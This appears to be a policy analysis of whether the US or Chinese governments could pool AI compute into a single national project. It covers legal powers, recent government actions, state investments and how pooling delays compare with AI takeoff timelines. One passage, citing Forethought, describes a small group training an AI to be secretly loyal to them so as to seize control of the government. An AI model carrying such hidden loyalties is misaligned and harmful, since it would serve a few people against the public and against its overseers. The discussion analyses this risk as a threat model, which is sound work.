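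Seizure would need a new law. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. With that authority, the government can pool a whole industry. In December 1917 it took over the country's competing railroads and ran them as one system until 1920. It based the owners' pay on their average income over the three years before the takeover. That formula would suit a mature railroad much better than an AI company whose revenue multiplies every year, so the AI company's owners would probably fight hard over the price.

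### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress extended the Act past September 2026, but only until December 11. The extension was part of the temporary budget, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 and became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to 2031, passed its House committee 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill as of August.

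Another short extension of the Act looks likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers expect a temporary budget lasting until February or March. On December 3 the Senate's majority leader took a procedural step toward combining that budget with the annual defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Either bill could extend the Act, but the two parties had not yet reached a deal.

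If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government would lose the power to issue new priority orders but could still use voluntary agreements, the weakest route. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that don't expire, including the one on voluntary agreements. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. An earlier lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, through the Gulf War, so a lapse doesn't mean Congress has abandoned the Act.

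### What the government could compel

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes a Title I power that the government uses all the time from one it has hardly used since the 1950s. The familiar power is the priority rating, which moves a government order to the front of a supplier's queue. A DX order outranks a DO order, and both outrank ordinary business. The supplier sells the same product it sells to everyone else, normally on its usual terms, so the sale price is its compensation. A separate section of the Act protects the supplier from damages if obeying the order makes it break a contract with another customer.

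The broader power lets the president make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips could plausibly meet that test, because the best-funded developers can't rent as many as they want. H.R. 7688 would also require a declared emergency, but a national emergency would qualify, and the president can declare one.

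Lawyers have mostly discussed these powers in connection with AI models. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue that Claude without those terms is the same product on different conditions, and the allocation power explicitly covers conditions. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. By default, federal rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side is certain to win, but that the broad allocation language favors the government.

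Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act doesn't clearly require companies to make new products. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress should have said so plainly if it meant to allow this, though some federal agencies read the Act more broadly. In one of the 2015–16 disputes over unlocking iPhones, a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government's position would be stronger here because the Act does authorize compulsion. But forced retraining could raise free-speech questions if courts treat a model's training as a form of expression.

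By the same reasoning, the government could more easily compel access to chips than to models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent out AI compute, so none of them could claim not to sell it. An order for a few thousand chips would resemble ordinary defense procurement, but an order for most of Microsoft's AI capacity would be much more legally doubtful, because courts are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers under ambiguous laws.

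New chips may be the simplest compute for Washington to pool. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about 1.9 million H100e a month, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A priority order could send a month or two of that output to one project without taking a running chip from anyone. The project would still need buildings and power for the chips, and Nvidia's other customers would have empty buildings while they waited for theirs.

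Control over chips also keeps its value longer than control over models. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading developer, expects a model that the government obtains by force to fall behind the best ones within a quarter. Chips stay useful for years, but they don't come with people who know how to use them. Meta had around a million H100e and hired top researchers from its rivals at very high salaries, yet jhallard judged in early 2026 that it had not caught up with the leaders. A government that moved chips to the most cooperative developer could waste many of them if that developer was weak.

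### What the government did in 2026

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is good evidence that the government is willing to coerce an AI company. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face an order under the Defense Production Act. This threat went much further than the Biden administration's use of the Act, which was to make developers report on their training and safety tests. The Pentagon ended the dispute by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so no court tested whether the Act could compel the company to accept the terms.

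Courts have since split over the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled against a parallel designation in August, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

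On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An executive order issued in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

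All of these actions concerned who could use a model and on what terms, and none moved any chips from one company to another. The supply-chain designation even works against pooling, because it pushes a leading developer away from the military. Rozenshtein points out that the designation is also hard to reconcile with the threat to use the Act, which was based on the premise that Anthropic's technology was essential to national defense.

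When the Trump administration has used the Act to expand supply, it has mostly offered money. It invoked Title III for several energy projects in April. In October it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Given this record, the administration is more likely to subsidize compute or buy a large amount of it than to order a company to hand over a data center, at least without a crisis.

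### The Manhattan Project proposal and the Genesis Mission

The best-known official proposal for a national project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at all kinds of intellectual work. The commission recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a DX rating for the supplies they need, which are the second and third routes in the table. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the recommendation didn't require the companies to merge or to put their chips into one project, so the program could have enlarged several competing projects at once.

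The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research in fields such as fusion and materials. Companies can contribute by agreement, but the order doesn't give the department control of their chips. The laboratories' own machines are small by the standards of the leading developers. One of the largest the department announced in 2025, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, was to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100e. That is around 2 percent of the working American stock at the end of 2025, and a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now. The Genesis Mission could give the government experience in running shared systems, but it doesn't create an American AGI project.

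### Owners, customers and staff

Even if the government had the legal power to take over a developer, doing so could damage the developer. jhallard describes how this might happen in a thought experiment about Anthropic. The government compels the company to retrain a model, a few senior researchers leave, and their teams slow down. Investors start to worry about political risk, so the company struggles to raise money for the compute it has promised to buy. The government guarantees those payments in return for board seats and classified work, which slow the company further. The government ends up controlling a developer that is no longer among the leaders.

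Anthropic's public conflict with the government, which lasted most of 2026, tested part of this scenario. Its share sale in November still succeeded, and its revenue kept growing fast. Investors and customers evidently tolerated a good deal of political risk. But the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model or give up its compute, so the later stages remain untested.

Cutting off customers would be a more immediate problem. Their payments cover much of what developers owe for compute, and a project that moved the chips into research would lose that revenue. The government would then have to pay the bills itself or let suppliers and their lenders take the loss. Many of the customers are also large employers with influence in Congress.

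Foreign shareholders complicate a merger or seizure. Funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and one from Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI. The funds would want compensation, and their governments might object. The United Arab Emirates also has large data center projects that the United States wants in its own supply of compute.

A company could get its case before a judge quickly. Rozenshtein expects a developer would obey an order under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Judges can sometimes grant one within days. But the threat of an order may be enough to get a company to agree. In the February dispute, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work without any order.

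Staff are the hardest part to compel. The Act's priority power excludes contracts of employment, and California, where most of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Many senior researchers are already rich, and some left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they disagreed about safety. But if the government merged all the developers, unhappy researchers could no longer move between them and would have to stay, retire or go abroad. The merged project might therefore keep more of its staff than jhallard's scenario implies, although unwilling researchers may not do their best work.

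### Whether one project would be better

Supporters of a single American project expect it to lengthen the country's lead over China and to give the government one organization to secure instead of several. A longer lead could also make AI development safer, because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. With only one project, American developers would no longer have to compromise on safety to stay ahead of each other.

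Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, questions most of this. They think China might respond by centralizing too, and might do so faster. China might also try harder to steal the project's models, or to slow the project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if Washington had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically harder, even with a bigger lead.

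Redwood Research's formula allows a rough estimate of how much a Chinese response would matter. Merging the five leading American developers at the end of 2025 would have given one project 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. The extra chips would have made research about 1.8 times as fast, before counting any gain from added staff or loss from fewer independent teams. If China had raised its largest project's share of the country's compute from 15 percent to two thirds, that project's research would have gone twice as fast. The ratio of American to Chinese research speed would then have been about a tenth lower than if neither country had pooled. If Washington had also cut off China's rented chips, the ratio would have been several percent higher. The estimate suggests that pooling by both countries would do little for the American lead.

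The main objection in Forethought's note is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose misconduct and no competitor pushing it to sell its best models to the public. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. A small group might train the AI to be secretly loyal to them and use it to take control of the government. The government could set rules to prevent this, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a project with no rivals would share its models only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could later change, whereas competing companies have to offer good products to survive.

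Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judge that centralization would do more harm than good, though they warn against confidence either way. They also list reasons they could be wrong, some of which look stronger now than in 2024. China may lack the compute to respond effectively, and it has fallen further behind since 2024. Regulation may fail to restrain competing American companies, and the government may be unable to secure several projects at once. Hadshar and Davidson also think AI itself is less likely to cause a catastrophe than many of their colleagues do. Someone who thinks that risk is higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower, safer project.

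Another answer is that centralization will happen anyway, so it is better to design the project well and early. Forethought finds this unconvincing. Rising costs favor fewer projects, but there is room for a second if revenue is more than double the cost of training. The government can also get what it needs through defense contracts. It could keep the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one to its rivals. Centralization could also be more limited, with one project doing only the initial training and safety tests and then sharing models close to its best with private companies.

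The February dispute gives some support to the worry about concentrated power. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its model for mass surveillance partly because it was a private company with other customers. Refusing would have been much harder for a single project built into the government. But several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms, so having many developers is a weak safeguard if the government needs only one to agree.

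## Whether Beijing could pool China's compute

Beijing has the power to direct a good deal of China's compute. A Chinese developer could hardly fight its government in court for months, as Anthropic has, and many people therefore assume that China could pool its chips by decree. The AI Futures Project's example, in which one project has two thirds of the country's chips, depends on something similar. So far, Beijing has used its power mainly to build up Huawei, keep technology in the country and spread AI through the economy, and has left most chips with the companies that own them.

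### Beijing's levers

Regulators can stop a Chinese company from doing almost anything. In 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, and in 2021 they pulled the ride-hailing company DiDi from app stores after it listed in New York. More recently, the government made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Pooling would require more of a company than a ban does, because the company would have to hand over machines, stop some of its own work and let its engineers help a rival.

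Beijing's influence over the supply of new chips is more directly useful. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials were rationing SMIC's output and steering it toward Huawei. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts 15 companies competing for that output. The government also influences what data centers buy. Any center with state support must use domestic chips, and Tao reports that projects already under way have had to replace foreign ones. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly pay up to half the electricity bill of large centers that use domestic chips.

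Officials could use the same influence to send Huawei's chips to one AI developer. But Huawei's entire expected output for 2026 would equal only half the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and perhaps an eighth of what OpenAI has now.

The state owns the big telecom operators, so it can direct them more readily than it can direct ByteDance. China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data center parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). China Telecom recently trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 of Huawei's 910C chips, according to iNews24's *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中* (2026). Those chips equal only about 6,000 H100e, going by Cottier's estimate for Horinger, though the company surely has more chips than it used for this model.

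A bigger problem is that the operators don't employ China's best AI researchers. Huawei's newest system, the Atlas 950, links up to 8,192 chips to work like one large computer. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Triolo expects the system's first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom operators and laboratories that need an all-Chinese system. Independent developers with reliable access to Nvidia chips will probably wait. The chips Beijing controls most directly are therefore mostly in different organizations from the researchers who could use them best.

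Beijing restricts those researchers' movements much more than Washington does. Since early 2026 some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have faced limits on foreign travel. Rules that took effect on September 15 let officials bar people from leaving the country if they might endanger its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips. A researcher who disliked a merger would find it hard to join a foreign rival. But Bloomberg suggests that the rules may lead ambitious people to leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to stop.

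### What the national computing network does

China's planning agency launched a program called East Data, West Computing in 2022. It has eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains. Most demand for computing comes from the coast, while western provinces have cheap power, low temperatures and plenty of land. The program sends work west, so that a startup in Shanghai can train its model on machines in Inner Mongolia.

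The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) adds a national network to connect these and other centers. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the network is meant to pool compute nationally and send jobs to underused centers. The government also wants to curb wasteful local building and move companies onto large public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. Triolo writes in the same forum that the government will explore building "ultra-large" AI clusters and will support compute leasing.

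A scheduling platform pools compute in a much weaker sense than an AI project does. It takes a customer's job, finds a center with suitable idle chips and runs the job there. The center's owner keeps the chips and can give them to someone else when the job ends. This works well for many small jobs that can run on chips while they are idle. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of matched chips for months. Reserving them would mean turning away other customers, and neither Schaefer nor Triolo describes any rule that would give one developer such priority. Faster lines like those of the 40-city network would make it easier to use distant chips together, but they wouldn't determine who gets them.

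Still, the network could help the government if it later decided to concentrate compute. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power across the country. If the monitoring is as good as the ministry suggests, officials should know where many of the chips are, as they would need to before reassigning them.

Idle chips would be the easiest to reassign, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for how many chips in local government centers are idle. Schaefer says local officials raced to build data centers to meet targets, often without regard for demand, so some centers are probably underused. CAICT, a state-backed think tank, puts China's cloud utilization rate at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States, but that rate measures how widely organizations have adopted shared cloud services.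 A company that runs its own servers day and night would lower the rate without having any idle chips.

The government's target for 2030 also suggests that it wants broad supply more than a race with OpenAI. The 9,800 exaflops reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) is about 9.8 million H100e, if the ministry means 16-bit speeds, as in earlier official totals. OpenAI alone may already have 7 million. China could reach the target by growing about 44 percent a year from the 1,590 exaflops that the official speech gave for 2025, while the world's AI compute recently grew 160 percent in one year. Officials may have set a target they expect to beat, as China has often done with clean energy. But a government that planned to outbuild the leading American companies would presumably aim higher.

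### Obstacles to a single pool

Local officials have little reason to give up compute. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor who sent the city's chips to a project in another province would get little credit on any of these.

Present incentives work against pooling. Many cities compete for AI companies with vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute. According to American Affairs, most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, and Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. At the price in Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, even $1.1 million would rent only about 40 H100e for a year, so the vouchers help many small developers but do very little for a large one. Provinces that want money from the national AI fund usually have to contribute their own, which gives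 them another reason to favor local companies.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent need their chips for apps and cloud customers. Graylin and colleagues find that Chinese developers earn little from chatbots at home, so moving chips from chatbots to a national project might cost less than expected. But the developers' revenue from abroad is growing, and a national project would put it at risk. The developers also have no obvious surplus of compute. MiniMax's founder called the shortage of compute the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model, which he graded 50 out of 100.

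Software is making China's mixture of chips easier to use. FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 kinds of chip from 21 manufacturers, so a developer can write a model once and run it on many of them. That would help a pooled project serve models and run small experiments on whatever chips it received, though it may not help much with combining different kinds of chip in one large training run.

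Smuggled Nvidia chips would be hard to collect. They came through many sellers, Nvidia won't repair them, and their owners probably wouldn't want to list them in an official inventory that could help American prosecutors. Beijing can't take control of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Graylin and colleagues say that frontier developers still do most of their training on those chips. The American restrictions of November are pushing those developers back toward chips in China. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that investors expect them to rely more on domestic compute. The restrictions may therefore reduce the total compute available to Chinese developers while giving Beijing control over a larger share of it.

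### Do China's leaders want a race to superintelligence?

Official policy mostly concerns the use of AI. In its AI Plus plan of August 2025, the State Council aims to integrate AI into 70 percent of six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan does not mention the United States or competition. China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026) describes a telecom plan in similar terms, as a way to link phone networks, satellites and computing power in one industrial system.

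Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and contributed to Graylin and colleagues' collection, thinks this reflects what Beijing wants. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping put openness at the center of China's AI strategy. Loke reads that as rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months would be decisive. It would be strange for a country to concentrate its chips to win a short lead and then give the resulting model away.

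But Beijing may not remain so open. Li (2026) reports in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that officials were considering controls on model weights (a model's trained parameters), training data and chip designs. Developers told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to keep their weights private, so officials may not have told them about the controls yet, or may disagree among themselves. If Beijing began keeping its best models in China, that would be stronger evidence of a race than speeches are.

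China also has some direct interest in AGI. The Five-Year Plan includes a promise to "explore" it, and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to it. The heads of Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have the same goal. According to American Affairs, there are new reasons to think that party officials take superintelligence seriously, but the central government hasn't yet settled on a single approach to AI. That seems right, since the government is supporting applications, robots and large language models at once. This is reasonable if it doesn't know which will matter most, though it would be awkward if the government wanted to put most of its chips into one of them.

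ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July 2026, includes a scenario in which Beijing keeps the best Chinese model for the state, makes Zhipu a national champion and persuades other developers to sign over compute in China and Southeast Asia. Four ChinaTalk staff put the chance of a scenario like this at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent. These figures are probably too high as estimates for pooling compute, because Beijing could keep a model secret without merging anyone's chips. They also predate the autumn's travel rules and state investments.

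Jordan Schneider, who gave the scenario a 15 percent chance, thinks the crackdown on technology companies taught Xi that the state can't produce frontier breakthroughs by itself. Irene Zhang, who gave it 45 percent, expects Beijing to be tempted to return to secret projects like those of the Cold War if it comes to see AI as a source of national power on a par with nuclear weapons. Even then, Zhang imagines the government partly absorbing Zhipu instead of building a laboratory from scratch, because China has so few top AI researchers.

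### Signs of consolidation in late 2026

The state has been buying into private developers, mainly through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund set up in January 2025. The fund doesn't publish a list of its investments, but Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) compiles one from company registrations and news reports. The table shows some of the main investments.

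| Company | Main business | Fund's stake | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | General models | 0.28% | About 980 million yuan |
| Kling AI | Video generation | About 1.14% | 1.4 billion yuan |
| Moonshot AI | General models | Unknown | Led a round of over $3.5 billion |
| iFlytek | Language and speech models | 0.80% | Unknown |
| Chaitin | AI security | 8.95% | Unknown |

These stakes are far too small to control a company's chips. Even if the fund spent all its money on DeepSeek at the price implied by its stake, it would own only about 17 percent of the company. Public records so far account for less than a tenth of the fund's money. It has also invested in several competing developers, and two other state funds have together backed dozens more AI companies. If the government were preparing to choose a champion, it would probably invest less in that company's rivals.

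DeepSeek is the most likely candidate. It raised over $7 billion in June, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest outside investors (Dina, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, 2026). Some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a round of nearly $16 billion in October (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). Graylin and colleagues call the company partly state-owned and think its valuation depends on the expectation that Beijing will support it. But Liang put enough money into the June round to keep control. The other investors had to join a partnership he manages (The Business Times, *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026).

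Chip deliveries would be better evidence of state backing than shares. In July, Liang reportedly had an allocation of only 16,000 Huawei chips, fewer than one would expect for the center of a national project. DeepSeek now plans to install 160,000 at a new site in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). If Huawei fills that order while other buyers wait, officials may well have helped. But even if each chip matched an H100, the order would equal only about 5 percent of the compute in China.

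Some consolidation is happening without a state plan. More than 100 models were shown at the Shanghai AI conference in 2025, and Graylin and colleagues found far fewer a year later. Companies that want customers abroad resist selling shares to the government because state ownership can make foreign buyers wary. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a national laboratory that would combine the leading developers or their chips.

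### The bomb program and the chip fund

Zhang's main precedent is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the program that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964, its hydrogen bomb in 1967 and its first satellite in 1970. It was so secret that some of its researchers could not speak publicly about it for decades. Mao's government also built cities in the remote west to hide weapons factories. Zhang argues that secrecy would be easier for an AI project because China is full of data centers and outsiders can't see which chips are inside them.

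The comparison is weaker in other respects. In the 1960s the state already owned the factories and laboratories it needed, and those facilities had no customers to lose. Its scientists were building a device that other countries had shown would work. A pooled AI project would take chips from private companies with hundreds of millions of users, and its rivals would keep improving while it got organized.

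China's long effort to make its own chips is a closer match. According to the Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, the industry advanced quickly under earlier state programs but failed to catch up because foreign companies moved faster and each new generation of chips was harder to make. Beijing responded by setting up a national chip fund in 2014, and chips became a national security priority after American sanctions began in 2018. The effort has received more than $100 billion in state support, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. As a result, Huawei can now make AI chips in large numbers, but Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is still about 26 times larger, measured in H100e.

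The chip fund also supplied nearly all the money in the new AI fund, which so far seems to be spreading it widely too. Before Beijing intensified its chip policy, Huawei's HiSilicon was the only Chinese company to have made a commercial breakthrough in chip design or manufacturing. Officials have since put Huawei first in line at SMIC. They could likewise put an AI developer first in line for Huawei's chips, which would be slower than seizing ByteDance's data centers but much easier to arrange.

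## How long pooling takes compared with a takeoff

A developer that is first in line for new chips may still wait years for a large pool. Seizing operating data centers would be quicker, but the new owner would need time to start using the chips. Either approach could help in a takeoff that lasts several years, but in a six-month takeoff, a project might have to rely on the compute it has at the start.

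### From a decision to useful work

No government has pooled a country's AI compute, so estimates of how long it would take have to come from smaller cases. The table's entries for clearance, software, links and trial runs are rough guesses.

| Step | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | Days | Months or years |
| Legal order and court challenges | Days | 2 to 7 months |
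| Release of chips from existing customers | Under a month | 4 to 6 months |
| Access and security clearance | Weeks | 6 months or more |
| Adapting software | Days | 6 months or more |
| Linking sites | No new links needed | A year or more |
| Trial runs | Weeks | 3 months |

Many of these steps can overlap. A willing owner might need about two months to hand chips to a developer that already uses the same make, while a contested pool with several makes of chip could take well over a year. Six months seems a reasonable middle estimate for research and for running AI workers, neither of which needs new links between sites.

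Governments can act fast once they decide to. Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. President Wilson announced the takeover of American railroads on December 26, 1917, and it took effect two days later, though Congress didn't settle the terms until March. But the same crews kept running the same trains after the takeover. A pooled AI project would have to switch chips to different work for different people, which takes longer than a change of ownership.

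Court challenges may add to the delay, though a judge can leave an order in force while the case continues. President Truman seized the steel mills on April 8, 1952, and lost in the Supreme Court on June 2. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis in February 2026, and courts issued the main rulings in August and September.

Security clearances could take longer than the legal steps. An American top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, although agencies can grant interim access sooner. A government in a hurry could let uncleared staff start work and accept the risk of leaks.

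The project would also have to test the pool before using it for a very large training run. Berg and Ho point out that developers usually work up to such a run through smaller experiments and trial runs, and that this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Extra chips can't shorten this process much, since each test depends on the one before.

### Reassigning chips that already run

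The best evidence on how fast a large block of chips can change hands is the lease of Colossus 1, which took one to two months to hand over. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced access to the whole site within the month. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026), capacity for the whole deal, including part of Colossus 2, ramps up over May and June at a reduced fee.

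Google's lease of about 110,000 SpaceX chips was slower. The companies signed on June 5 and Google began paying the full fee in October, according to terms quoted in *SpaceX*, from the newsletter robonomics. The four-month wait may mean SpaceX was still installing some of the chips.

Both cases probably understate how long a national pool would take. SpaceX had already moved its own training off Colossus 1, and Anthropic first used the site to serve its subscribers, which needs little coordination between sites. A project that wanted one large training run might first have to fix problems like the aging network, which Constantin partly blames for SpaceX's trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other campuses.

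Most chips also have users already. The cloud company CoreWeave's contracts for new capacity average about five years, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In the spring it had sold nearly all its capacity for 2026, and it was still sold out in August, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026). Waiting for contracts to expire might not free many chips. The customer on CoreWeave's first contract for more than 10,000 H100s renewed it two quarters early.

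Hardware rarely prevents a change of users. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Intrator said the company could move its infrastructure from one client to another, for either training or inference. CoreWeave also sells some capacity on terms that let it interrupt the customer's use. A government could take over that capacity within days, but for most of the rest it would have to break contracts or pay customers to leave.

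Even an unusually short contract may delay pooling too long. According to the dates Cape Fear Advisors give, the earliest that SpaceX could, under the normal terms, take back the chips it rents to Anthropic is early April 2027 for one agreement and late May for the other. Starting from early December 2026, SpaceX would have to wait four to six months.

### Moving chips or building new sites

Moving chips to another campus takes longer than reassigning them, because the owner has to dismantle, ship and reinstall them. CoreWeave's installation times suggest roughly how long reinstallation takes. Epoch AI found that the company took about three months to install delivered hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by late that year. In 2026 CoreWeave said it needed one to two months to equip a powered shell, a finished building with electricity but no computers, and usually earned revenue from it by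 the third month.

Those times apply only if a suitable building is ready. In late 2025 one developer finished a building behind schedule, which pushed most of the affected installation into the next quarter. Intrator said the industry had enough power at the time but not enough powered shells.

Starting from an empty site takes longer still. The first phase of Stargate Abilene, with 147 MW of power, took 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Colossus 1 took only four months, but Berg and Ho note that 16 months is normally impressive for such a project. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and that building a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years.

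Pooling new capacity wouldn't interrupt existing work, as pooling running chips would. A government could assign each new data hall and the chips meant for it to one developer as the hall opened. The hall would start work on its original schedule, and only the customer waiting for it would lose out. At the rate the American stock is growing, this could create a very large pool within a year.

### How long a takeoff might last

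Estimates of takeoff length are hard to compare because they start and end at different milestones. The AI Futures Project starts from an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research without people. The last is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that beats the best humans at nearly all mental work by twice the margin between those humans and the median professional.

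*AI 2027* puts roughly this sequence within a single year. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team included specific details to make it useful, knowing that details make any story less likely. Nearly all of them thought 2027 was at or close to the most likely year for the takeoff, which is a weaker claim than expecting it that year.

Forethought estimates how much progress would follow once AI has fully automated AI research. Among the slower forecasts, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with no sudden jump to superintelligence.

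| Estimate | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Months |
| AI Futures Project, fastest simulations | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence | Months |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecast | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
| Forethought | Automated AI research | 3 years of progress at the old pace | 60% chance of under 1 year |
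| Forethought | Automated AI research | 10 years of progress at the old pace | 20% chance of under 1 year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Today | Wide economic change | Decades |

Lifland's forecast dates from December 2025 and includes some judgment. The model alone gave 26 percent for under one year and 43 percent for under three years. Lifland raised the second figure most, because AI could also speed up chip design and production, which the model does not include.

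The group later found a reason to expect slower takeoffs. Developers can't benefit from many of their improvements until they train a new model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added this training time to the group's forecasting model. In a quarter of the simulations, one of the three forecasters also set a six-month minimum for the time from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, to allow for unforeseen delays.

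In the fastest simulations, better research taste keeps progress accelerating without more chips, while in the slowest, progress fizzles out until the project gets more compute. A late pool would therefore mainly miss the fast takeoffs, where it would have helped least.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a takeoff lasts T months and pooling multiplies the project's compute by m after a delay of d months. The project has its original compute for d/T of the takeoff and m times as much for the rest, so its average compute is

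average compute = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − d/T)

where 1 is the project's compute before pooling. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute. With an m of 4.5, a takeoff of 12 months and a delay of 6 months, the average is

1 + 3.5 × 0.5 = 2.75

If the delay is 12 months, the takeoff is over before the pool is ready, so the project gains nothing. If the chips arrive gradually, d is their average arrival time. The table uses an m of 4.5 throughout.

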